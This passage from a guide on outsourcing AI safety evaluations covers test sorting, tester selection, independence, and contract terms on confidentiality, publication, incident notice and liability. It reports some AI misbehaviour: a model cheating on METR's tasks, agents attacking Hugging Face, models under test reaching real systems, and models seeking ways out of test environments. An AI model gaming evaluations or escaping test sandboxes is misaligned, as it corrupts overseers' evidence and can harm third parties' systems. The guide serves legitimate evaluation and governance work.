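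People can also overestimate how much of the work is secret. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the work of writing tests for biological risk needs no security clearance. For instance, a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory troubleshooting without including anything classified.

Some checks make sense only to people who know how the developer trained the model. If a new checkpoint stops using one of its tools, the explanation may be in recent training data, which a contractor probably can't see. The developer's own staff are also better placed to run checks that are repeated often, since they might want to run a quick test on every checkpoint without negotiating with a supplier each time.

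Outside expertise is becoming more available. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has worked with the consulting company Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. It is too early to know how good such practices will be, so a developer should ask for evidence of skill in the particular check it needs.

The developer nearly always gains from a result that makes release easier, so it is more useful to ask how much room a check leaves for getting one. Scoring against an answer key leaves very little. Where a check leaves a lot of room, as a written judgement does, an independent evaluation or a methodology review is a better remedy than a contractor.

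Weighing these answers together takes some judgement. If the developer cannot specify the task or easily check the result, it should normally keep its staff involved, because otherwise the contractor will make decisions that nobody reviews. Deep access, dangerous information and frequent repetition make outside work harder, but a developer can sometimes manage these difficulties, for example by having the contractor work on its premises. If only outsiders have the skill, the developer has to hire someone anyway, and the other answers determine how closely its staff need to work with them.

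### Ten checks, sorted

In the table below, "hand over" means a contractor does the work and staff verify it, and "share" means they split the work. "Keep" means staff do the work, although outsiders may still review it. No published source sorts the checks this way, so the answers and the sorting are judgements made for this reference.

| Check | Can the developer specify it? | Cheap to verify? | Model access | Secret or dangerous information | Needs training knowledge? | How often | Where the skill is | Room to favour an answer | Sorting |
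|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed question set before release | Yes, with care | Yes | Filters on and off | Sometimes | No | Each release | Both | Little | Hand over |
| Building test environments | Mostly | Yes | Little or none | Sometimes | No | Every few months | Both | Some | Hand over |
| Testing refusals in many languages | Yes | Yes | Same as users | Some | No | Each release | Mostly outside | Little | Hand over |
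| Laboratory trials | Yes | Partly | Same as users, or helpful-only | Some | No | Rarely | Mostly outside | Some | Hand over |
| Expert biology probing | Partly | No | Helpful-only | Yes | A little | Major releases | Mostly outside | Some | Share |
| Attacking safeguards | Partly | Successes only | From users' access to full internals | Yes | A little | Each change | Both | Some | Share |
| Investigating unwanted behaviour | No | Rarely | Transcripts, reasoning, training records | Yes | Yes | As it appears | Both | A lot | Share |
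| Quick tests on every checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Unreleased versions | Sometimes | Some | Constantly | Both | Little | Keep |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (retraining a model to be dangerous) | Partly | No | Weights and training tools | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Mostly inside | A lot | Keep |
| Release judgement | No | No | All the evidence | Yes | Yes | Each release | Inside | A lot | Keep |

Running a fixed question set is the easiest job to hand over. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies, notes that automated tests are easy to scale and to apply consistently to different models. But if staff want to run the set on every checkpoint, it belongs under "keep", so the table lists quick tests separately.

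Building environments and questions is a good job for a contractor, because the builder often doesn't need access to the new model. For its test on errors in unpublished protocols, OpenAI asked scientists to write out laboratory procedures they had personally used, then invent realistic mistakes in them. Other experts reviewed the results before independent scientists attempted the questions to provide a human baseline. A developer can use similar reviews and trials to decide whether to accept a contractor's test. It should also try the test on existing models, since a test can be too hard to be informative. In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could break into any of its five simulated networks without hints, so OpenAI could tell that they were all below some level, but not which was closest to it.

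Laboratory trials need participants, laboratory space and scientists to supervise the work, and AI companies usually have little of any of these. Repeating a trial is expensive, but the developer can agree on the analysis with the contractor in advance and inspect the records afterwards. Tests of refusals in other languages are easier to check, because a second fluent speaker can review a sample.

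The way outsiders and staff split the shared checks depends on the check. Biology probing needs outside experts who know what would help an attacker and staff who know how to get the model to perform at its best. Outsiders can attack safeguards as a determined user would while staff look for weaknesses visible only from inside, and a working attack is good evidence whoever finds it. Outsiders are also useful for finding unwanted behaviour that staff missed, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra's attacks on outside targets, but explaining that behaviour usually requires training records.

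The release judgement stays with the developer because it depends on all the evidence and on how much risk the company is willing to accept. This judgement also leaves the most room for wishful thinking, so there is a particularly strong case for having an outsider read the written argument behind it.

### Criteria for who should write a test

The closest published guide to this problem is by Thurnherr and colleagues, who advise governments on who should *develop* tests, meaning who should write the questions, build the environments and set the scoring rules. They consider four arrangements: a government AI institute develops the test alone, the institute develops it jointly with contractors, the institute pays third parties to develop it independently, or an AI company develops it.

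The abstract refers to nine criteria, but the list in the text has eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject knowledge is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently someone needs the test
- how well the test developer's incentives fit the aim of preventing the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it needs
- what it costs to develop
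- what technical skill it takes
- how easily others can verify that the test works, which includes how well its makers document it.

The access a contractor needs depends on the check. Contractors can write a test that works on any model without seeing the new one, but they need access to a model to tune a method to it. Misuse tests require deeper access if the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because attackers will have the same access. Companies are more reluctant to share a model before release than after.

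Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps, first asking which bodies are capable of developing the test and then which of those are suitable. A suitable body is quick, efficient, and independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a capable body has the wrong incentives, they ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work, and how soon.

The paper's three worked examples lead to two different recommendations. The first example tests whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access to the model. The paper assigns this test to government institutes because it could need classified information. The second studies whether a model helps people when it provides only unclassified biological information, and the third tests for hacking misuse through ordinary access. For both, the paper recommends that governments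 fund several third parties and possibly also require AI companies to develop some verifiable tests. The examples also take account of how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the testing is, two factors missing from the list.

A developer can use the two steps directly. Considering capability first keeps it from choosing an independent firm that can't do the work. The treatment of incentives is also useful, because a conflict of interest does less damage when others can easily verify the result. But the criteria need some adjustment for running a test, because they leave out how often staff must repeat it. A firm that could write an excellent test might be far too slow to run it on every checkpoint.

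Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that developing, running and interpreting a test are hard to separate clearly. Someone who interprets a score may need to know a lot about how the test was developed. A developer that buys a test from one firm and hires another to run it should therefore pay the first firm to stay available for questions.

### Why outsiders reviewed the gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI's worst-case experiment on gpt-oss was a poor candidate for handing over to contractors. OpenAI and one of its outside reviewers have described what they did instead.

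After OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it could not take them back or add protections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The staff assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

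Few outside organisations could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI judged that an outside attempt probably would not have revealed the worst case, and it asked for a review instead. If a team with weaker tools had failed to make the model dangerous, those tools might have been the only cause. This is a good reason to ask for a review, although the arrangement also suited OpenAI, which kept control of the experiment. A well-funded outsider could try something similar after the release, but by then nobody could withdraw the model.

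The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and the test setup, and results from an earlier trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour session with the staff who wrote the paper. Sharing a draft was sensible because reviewers can help more before the developer finishes the experiment.

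OpenAI kept the scope narrow. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to concern either drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had included safeguards. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. A time limit is understandable before a launch, but this one excludes any flaw that would take a month to fix, however serious.

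The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. METR alone made 17, six of them urgent.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, OpenAI's test on errors in published protocols. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a mistake in ProtocolQA could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test. OpenAI corrected faults in an earlier version that had made models look better than they were, and re-ran all the models. The correction made the models look less dangerous, which shows why a good reviewer looks for errors that overstate danger as well as errors that understate it.

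OpenAI also added training data about errors in laboratory procedures, created the new test based on unpublished procedures, and replaced an outdated virology test with the current version. It reported refusals separately from wrong answers, explained what it assumed about attackers with few resources, and tested a stronger harness for hacking.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The first was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided evidence that no other test did. The second was to run all the tests with a harness that makes several attempts and picks the best one, which OpenAI expected to add little. The third was to compare refusals between open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would be uninformative.

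The retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below it on the others. The extra training did little to improve its hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, partly because their training data was limited and their harness fairly simple.

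It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's usual pre-publication review affected these results. OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, asked METR to remove a comparison of the published paper with the earlier draft from the discussion of one of METR's recommendations. METR says its conclusions did not change.

That recommendation was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the changes it made, but METR considers the request only partly addressed. OpenAI first told METR that it makes a holistic judgement, then that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

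The review therefore improved the experiment but did not cover the rule for interpreting its results. Another developer could avoid this problem by showing reviewers its thresholds before running the tests. METR suggests something similar as a compromise for companies unwilling to publish fixed thresholds.

### What outsiders add

Outside specialists are most clearly worth paying for when the developer has nobody with comparable expertise. OpenAI designed its long-form questions about biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, which had experience with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. However, Thurnherr and colleagues say that few people are proficient at developing biosecurity tests. If every developer hires the same few specialists, their tests will share the same blind spots.

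The argument that contractors add capacity is weaker than it looks. In a post from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, quotes Anthropic as saying that its collaboration with METR required "significant science and engineering support on our end". The staff who provide that support before a launch are likely to be the ones already short of time. The post also estimates that an expert might spend about 10 hours probing a model, while a specialist team might spend about 10,000 hours developing a set of tests, or roughly five years of work for one person. A developer can hire experts for a few hours each at fairly short notice, but it has to order new tests long before it needs them.

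Outsiders can also bring new methods. The Frontier Model Forum mentions techniques from traditional software security and from the safety analysis of high-risk industries. This benefit conflicts with the need for a complete specification, because a contractor that follows the developer's instructions exactly will not introduce a new method, and improvised tests produce results that are harder to compare and verify. The simplest solution is probably to buy both a fixed set of tests for the threshold and some time for the contractor to try whatever seems promising.

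Something similar applies to self-confirmation, the tendency to find what one expected. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against this. METR could raise problems with ProtocolQA because OpenAI had asked it to criticise the method, which a contractor hired only to run the test is not paid to do. Developers could get some of this benefit from ordinary contracted testing by also paying the contractor for a short memo on the test's flaws.

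In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) speaks for a group from universities, security, the AI industry and civil society. He praises the companies' internal teams but argues that general-purpose systems have too many possible flaws for those teams to cover. He estimates that about a billion people use the systems, in dozens of languages, and doubts that every team has a fluent speaker of each one. Outsiders can include doctors, lawyers and journalists as well as security researchers, and those with no tie to the company are the most independent.

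Longpre sees internal teams, invited testers and unaffiliated outsiders as complementary, but his main proposal is for testing after release, with legal protection for people who look for flaws, a standard way to report them and payment for what they find. A hired firm that tests a model before release addresses only part of his concern. It can supply the missing languages and professions, but not the variety of people who might notice something odd in daily use.

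### What staff do better

The main argument for keeping checks in-house is that staff know the system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) assigns AI developers primary responsibility for evaluating their systems because they know and control what they build. The same paper describes companies that build applications as better placed to test how people interact with them. A model's developer may not know the most about how a hospital will use it, for example.

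A related view is that outside contractors should focus on faults that harm other people more than the developer, such as a model helping with weapons. Developers already want to find faults that cost them money, such as a training flaw that lets the model earn rewards without learning the task. Their engineers also know their own training software far better than a contractor could.

This seems right as a rule for where to spend money first. But outsiders can also help with the other faults, because members of one team tend to overlook the same things. Software companies have strong commercial reasons to fix security holes, and many employ excellent security staff, yet they still pay outsiders to look for more. Longpre reports that Google paid $12 million in one year to researchers who found flaws in its software.

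Speed is another advantage of using staff. SecureBio reviewed the gpt-oss method and also ran its own biology tests, comparing the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open model available to it at the time. Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, appeared after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI staff made the new comparisons. They found the newer models were competitive with gpt-oss, which mattered because OpenAI wanted to know whether its release would make open models significantly more dangerous. A contract for outside tests should probably set aside time to repeat them if newer models appear.

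Sharing an unreleased model also risks leaks, which AI Lab Watch says could include product features, release dates, information about the model's abilities and demonstrations of bad behaviour. The first two are mostly commercial concerns, and a developer should treat them less seriously than a leak of dangerous biological information. The risk of an embarrassing demonstration is a particularly poor reason to keep testers away, since finding bad behaviour is a large part of their job.

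The loss of in-house skill is slower and easier to overlook. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably considers it an advantage that companies can use outside experts without maintaining large teams for every risk. But if nobody at the company has run a hacking test for two years, nobody there can tell whether the contractor ran one well. The developer would then have lost the easy verification that justified handing over the work. Staff could guard against this by running a small part of each contracted test themselves.

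Dividing the work can also leave people unsure who is responsible for the whole. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed gpt-oss might easily think that METR had approved its release, which it was never asked to consider. Inside the company, the test team and the contractor may each assume that the other checked the setup. For each check, the developer should name one employee who decides whether the result is good enough to rely on, even if a contractor did all the testing.

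## Choosing an outside tester and writing the contract

A developer that has decided to outsource a check has few firms to choose from. There are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on outside verification of AI. Many evaluation organisations specialise, so only a handful could run any one check. Demand is also rising. In late September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

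### Who is available in late 2026

The best-known testers include non-profits. METR does not accept payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, so a developer can invite METR to evaluate a model but cannot hire it. SecureBio charges for some of its work. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. This growth adds capacity, but it also means that at least two-thirds of the team at the end of the year had been there for less than a year. SecureBio also belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Such income makes a tester less dependent on developers. Apollo Research is the usual choice for tests of deception.

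The commercial firms differ a lot. Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million. Vals AI scores models on professional work such as law and finance. Scale AI started out selling labelled training data and now also runs evaluations. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so Meta's rivals have good reason to hesitate before sending it an unreleased model.

Consultancies are entering the market, starting with Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. They can supply many staff quickly and know how to document a process, but they have less of a track record in drawing out a model's abilities.

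Government institutes set their own priorities, so a developer can't simply order tests from them. Their international network has ten members, including the UK, the US, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. A developer should welcome their tests but not rely on them to complete its own checks on time.

Published figures on staff and income are incomplete, so a buyer should ask each candidate how many of its people could do this test and what share of its income comes from its largest customer.

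### Judging competence

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to show that they can design a test, apply a method, interpret the result, and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. They suggest independent proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use for their staff. Training and certification for evaluators are not yet fully in place, so buyers have to check an evaluator's competence themselves.

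A small paid trial is probably the best way to choose a tester. The developer could give each candidate an older model that its own staff have tested thoroughly, along with a task that contains a deliberate fault, such as an answer left in a file the model can open. A good tester should get roughly the same score as the staff, notice the fault and describe how it affected the result. A tester whose score is much too low may be poor at eliciting the model's full abilities.

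A tester's published work can show whether it recognises weak evidence. When METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. A less careful tester could have reported only the 11-hour figure, which followed METR's standard method.

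References from past customers will help less than usual, because confidentiality terms may stop those customers from discussing what the tester found. Buyers can still ask to see a redacted report and ask whether the tester has ever corrected a report. SecureBio says it publishes errata when it finds mistakes or changes its mind. It also keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the shared ones to see whether the shared ones have leaked into training.

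The people who do the testing matter more than the firm that employs them. Experienced penetration testers may know very little about choosing a harness for a language model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that teams will need a mix of skills, including adversarial testing, data analysis and knowledge of the field where people will use the system. The contract should therefore name the staff who will do the work, or at least their qualifications, and require the developer's agreement before the tester replaces them.

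### When several developers hire the same firm

Leading developers already share testers. In a 2025 comparison of developers' outside testing, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, found that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had each tested both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

Some sharing of testers between companies is useful, because a tester that has seen several companies' models can tell what is unusual. But a fault at a shared tester affects all its customers at once. After models under test reached real systems in summer 2026, Irregular said that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to the same problem in one evaluation scenario, according to a commentary in the security publication SC Media. A customer could have been exposed to that problem however well it had written its own contract.

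Errors of judgement can spread in the same way. Kalkar and colleagues worry about an ideological monoculture. They describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies being tested, and say the two groups share social networks and have similar ideas about which risks matter.

A testing firm that several developers share can also run short of people. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Two developers that launch within the same two weeks may want the same specialists. A developer can pay to reserve their time, but a small firm can't keep many people idle in case a launch date moves.

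Hiring a second firm to repeat a sample of the work helps with all of these problems, provided the second firm uses its own infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the necessary range of expertise, which would also let smaller firms gain experience. The developer should keep its own copy of the specification and the test materials so that another firm can take over. Otherwise it may be unable to leave a supplier that becomes unreliable or is bought by a competitor.

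### Who selects, who pays and who can decline to renew

The power to select or drop a tester can affect its independence as much as payment does, although people often treat payment as the main factor.

A developer that chooses its own tester can pick one it expects to be lenient, or one with other reasons to stay friendly. OpenAI's nine outside testers for GPT-5 included Microsoft, one of its largest investors. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic, while another part of Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not acknowledge the potential conflict. Neither arrangement proves that anyone softened a finding, but readers cannot give Accenture's conclusions full weight without knowing whether its evaluators' pay or careers depend on its other business with Anthropic.

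Developers and testers take three broad approaches to payment. OpenAI offers to pay testers regardless of their results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no payment for other engagements, and discloses which engagements were paid. METR takes no fee, but it accepts model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's promise that the fee won't depend on a favourable result matters, because the result would otherwise be worthless. But the promise covers only the current job. A tester that reports unfavourable results may receive its full fee but get no more work from the company, and it can worry about this even if OpenAI has no such intention.

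METR's policy removes the fee, but the company can still withhold its next model. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff, and that some people involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

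Critics see evaluators' dependence on AI companies as the central problem. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which control the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or only permit it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Harsher critics say that evaluators end up giving the companies good publicity.

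*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the infrastructure, such as computing power, funding and access to models. It counts a philanthropic grant as giving the evaluator control, but free credits from a provider as giving only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises it covers, evaluators who had authority over design but not infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. METR is far better funded and better known than most of those groups, but by this measure it also has only partial control.

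The critics are right about the incentive, but there is less evidence that it has distorted published findings. METR has been willing to embarrass OpenAI. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a record rate of cheating, and its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, revealed the scale of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Findings that evaluators decided not to pursue would be harder to detect.

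A tester is least likely to lose its next contract for reporting a bad result if the current contract covers several releases and lets the developer end it early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. Someone with no responsibility for the launch date should choose the tester and record the reasons for any decision not to renew. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between a company and its auditor. A long cooling-off period would have serious drawbacks in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the people with the necessary expertise will probably have met before.

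### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

Good experimental evidence on these incentives comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator.

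The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- other technicians went back to re-measure a random sample of the readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

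Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to pass them.

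The changes were tested together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing or dropping their auditors, the central fund stopped them from controlling the fee, and re-measurement made lying risky. A developer that adopts only a fixed fee should not expect the full effect.

The findings apply only partly to AI. A Gujarati factory wanted a report that would satisfy the regulator and had little interest in what its actual emissions were. A developer that pays for a hacking test often wants an accurate result, especially if a mistake would endanger its own systems. The comparison is closest when the developer will show the result to someone else, or when a bad score would delay a launch.

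Particulate pollution has a legal limit and a standard measuring instrument, whereas two competent, honest testers can disagree about a model's hacking ability. Random assignment also needs many qualified auditors. With only two or three suitable firms, it would do little to change who gets the work, although it would still stop the developer from choosing its favourite each time.

A developer can copy some of the package on its own. It can fix the fee in advance and pay it from a budget that the product team doesn't control. It can also re-run a random sample of the contractor's tests and pay a bonus if the contractor's records are complete and the new results match its scores, whether or not those scores are favorable. It is harder for one company to credibly change who selects the tester.

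A shared fund would go further by weakening the link between a tester and any one customer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and making the first payment. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so someone else would have to choose the testers for the fund to reproduce the Gujarat results.

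### The AEF-1 conditions

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the public launch of the Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, and a new standard for their work. Its standard, AEF-1, deals with access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom of analysis, transparent methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped to write it, applies the conditions on independence as follows:

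- Funding never depends on the results, and public reports disclose whether there was any.
- No AI developer has organisational or financial control over the work.
- The evaluator decides the methods and controls the analysis, the interpretation and the writing.
- The developer may see the report early to identify confidential business information, but may not remove unfavourable findings.
- The evaluator states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

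AEF-1 is voluntary, and one of SecureBio's disclosures shows how little it protects testing time when a launch is hurried. The standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five for GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and reported the shortfall, so readers at least know to treat the assessment as a quick one, which they could not have learned from the scores.

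Contracted testing cannot meet the condition on methods, but the other conditions suit it quite well. In particular, a contractor should always be free to tell the developer's leadership in writing that a redaction or a lack of time has made the result unreliable.

### Scope and stop conditions

The contract should include a written test plan. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that, before testing begins, an evaluator record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Any later change needs a written reason, and the report should separate planned tests from those the tester thought of along the way. This stops either side from quietly redefining the test after seeing the scores, but still lets the tester follow an interesting lead.

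The plan should also cover a late start. If the developer delivers the model two days late, the tester either gets two more days or removes named tests from the scope, and the report lists what it removed. Without this clause, the tester will be under pressure to rush all the tests.

For hacking tests, the parties can take much of the scope clause from ordinary penetration testing. They list the permitted targets, the excluded systems and the login details the tester may use. They also agree on stop conditions, which are events that require the tester to halt immediately, such as contact with any system that isn't a permitted target or an internet connection that should not exist. The tester should be able to stop without the developer's permission and without losing its fee, since otherwise it has a financial reason to continue. SecureBio similarly reserves the right to modify or decline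 an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate.

### Confidentiality

The contract excerpts from OpenAI protect much more than the tester's results. One covers anything the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology while doing the work, except information that was already public, that the supplier already had, or that it properly received from someone else. The supplier may use the covered information only to perform its services.

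The definition also includes the terms of the agreement itself. This is common in commercial contracts but bad for safety testing, because readers need to know the terms to judge the result. A tester bound by it would need permission to reveal how long it had access, who could veto its report, or whether it was paid. OpenAI does give some testers that permission, as SecureBio's disclosures show, but it would be simpler to exclude such facts from the definition.

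Another excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as the recipient makes reasonable efforts to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. It doesn't cover a tester who discovers a serious danger and wants to warn a regulator voluntarily. A contract could name the official bodies the tester may approach and specify how the tester should protect secrets when doing so.

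Testers with several customers must also keep each developer's secrets from the others. The contract should require separate storage and, for the most sensitive work, separate staff. A firm of ten people may be too small to do this, in which case the developer should share less.

### Publication and the right of review

The Future of Life Institute comparison, which relied partly on companies' own survey answers, showed that developers' terms on publication varied considerably. It found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it covered.

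| Developer | Does it name its testers? | May they publish? | Does the developer keep the test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, after company review and possible redaction | No, it uses settings that prevent storage |
| OpenAI | Yes | Freely for tests run independently on the released model; with prior approval for tests before release | Not if the tester requests this and it is technically feasible |
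| Google DeepMind | No | Not stated | No, unless the tester agrees to share it |
| xAI | No | Yes, after company review and possible redaction | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes, without approval once the model is released | No |

Google DeepMind paid its testers for their time and let them choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. This is a reasonable way to buy expert labour, but it gives the public very little independent evidence, particularly as nobody outside the company knows who the testers were.

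A developer's right to review a tester's report can be broader in the contract than in practice. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It also warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

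The understanding seems to have worked, but it depends on the people who made it. A new legal team or a much more damaging finding could strain it just when it is needed. SecureBio's rule that developers may not remove unfavourable findings would also conflict with the approval right in OpenAI's excerpt, unless their actual contract narrows that right.

For an independent evaluation, it is better to put the understanding in the contract. The developer gets a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to point out confidential information and factual errors. If it doesn't reply in that time, the tester may publish. If the two disagree about a redaction, they send the passage to a person they chose in advance. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for licensed evaluators, with an arbitration authority for disputes about access and a separate expert panel for disputes about findings.

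A contractor does not normally control publication, so its main concern is that the developer describes the work accurately. OpenAI lets evaluators check its summaries for factual accuracy but keeps the final say over what goes into a system card. A contractor should ask for the right to publish a short correction if a summary is wrong. SecureBio avoids some of this problem by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's.

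### Keeping records and tracing faults

Most of the developers in the table do not keep what testers type into a model or what the model replies. This protects the tester's private questions, which would lose their value if they got into training data. SecureBio also forbids companies from training on its evaluations and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to train for.

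When a contractor runs the developer's own questions, the developer already knows them and should receive the full transcripts. When the tests belong to the tester, the contract should say how long the tester must keep the transcripts and who may inspect them, because the tester's copy may be the only record if the developer keeps none. A year seems a sensible minimum for ordinary material. Answers containing dangerous biological information may need much tighter storage or earlier destruction.

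The SC Media commentary, written after the incidents of summer 2026, argues for a dated record of every run. The record would include the version of the harness or environment, the actual network access, the list of targets, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and what evidence was retained. A contractual promise that the environment is isolated can't replace this record, because the record is most useful when that promise turns out to be false.

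The commentary then proposes two clauses, the first of which covers notice of incidents. Ordinary contracts require a tester to tell a customer when something goes wrong in that customer's own test. A tester might run hacking tests for two developers on the same system and discover during the second developer's test that the supposedly closed network has been open for months. An ordinary clause might not require it to tell the first developer.

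The new clause would require the tester to notify a customer of any material fault in a configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs passed through, no matter whose test revealed it. The notice should identify the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any traffic to outside networks, and the evidence that the tester has examined or cannot find. Limiting the clause to material faults in systems the customer used prevents too many notices about trivial bugs.

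The second clause gives the developer the right to have its past runs checked when a fault appears. The tester must compare those runs with the faulty configuration and report which were affected. The developer can then work out whether its model accessed someone else's computers and whether any scores it used in a release decision are unreliable.

Tracing can be difficult because logs expire and the team that ran the test may not be the team that maintained the harness. If the tester has not kept the right records, the clause will only lead to an expensive investigation and an uncertain answer. Before signing, a developer should therefore pick an old run, ask the tester which configuration it used, and see how long the tester takes to find out.

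Both clauses seem a light burden compared with the harm they address, and they would be useful even to a small customer with little influence over the tester. They should bind the developer as well as the tester. If the developer later discovers that it supplied the wrong checkpoint, or that a safeguard was off when it should have been on, the tester needs to know so that it can correct its report. A first notice should arrive quickly, perhaps within a day, and the details can follow as the tester establishes them.

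### Liability

OpenAI's published excerpts contain no clause on who pays if a test causes harm. If a model breaks into a third party's website during a test, the developer and the tester can plausibly blame each other, because the developer may have supplied the model without its usual protections and the tester supplied the network that was supposed to contain it.

The fairest way to divide the cost is for each party to pay for what it controls. The tester should pay for faults in its environment and for departures from the agreed scope. The developer should pay if it withheld something relevant, such as earlier signs that the model looked for ways out of test environments. The contract only divides the cost between these two parties, so the owner of the website keeps any claim it has against either.

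Commercial contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees it received. For a small tester, that limit might be far below the damage, but even with unlimited liability the firm could pay only what it has. The usual solution is insurance. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, which suggests that a buyer should check whether the tester's policy covers a model acting on its own.

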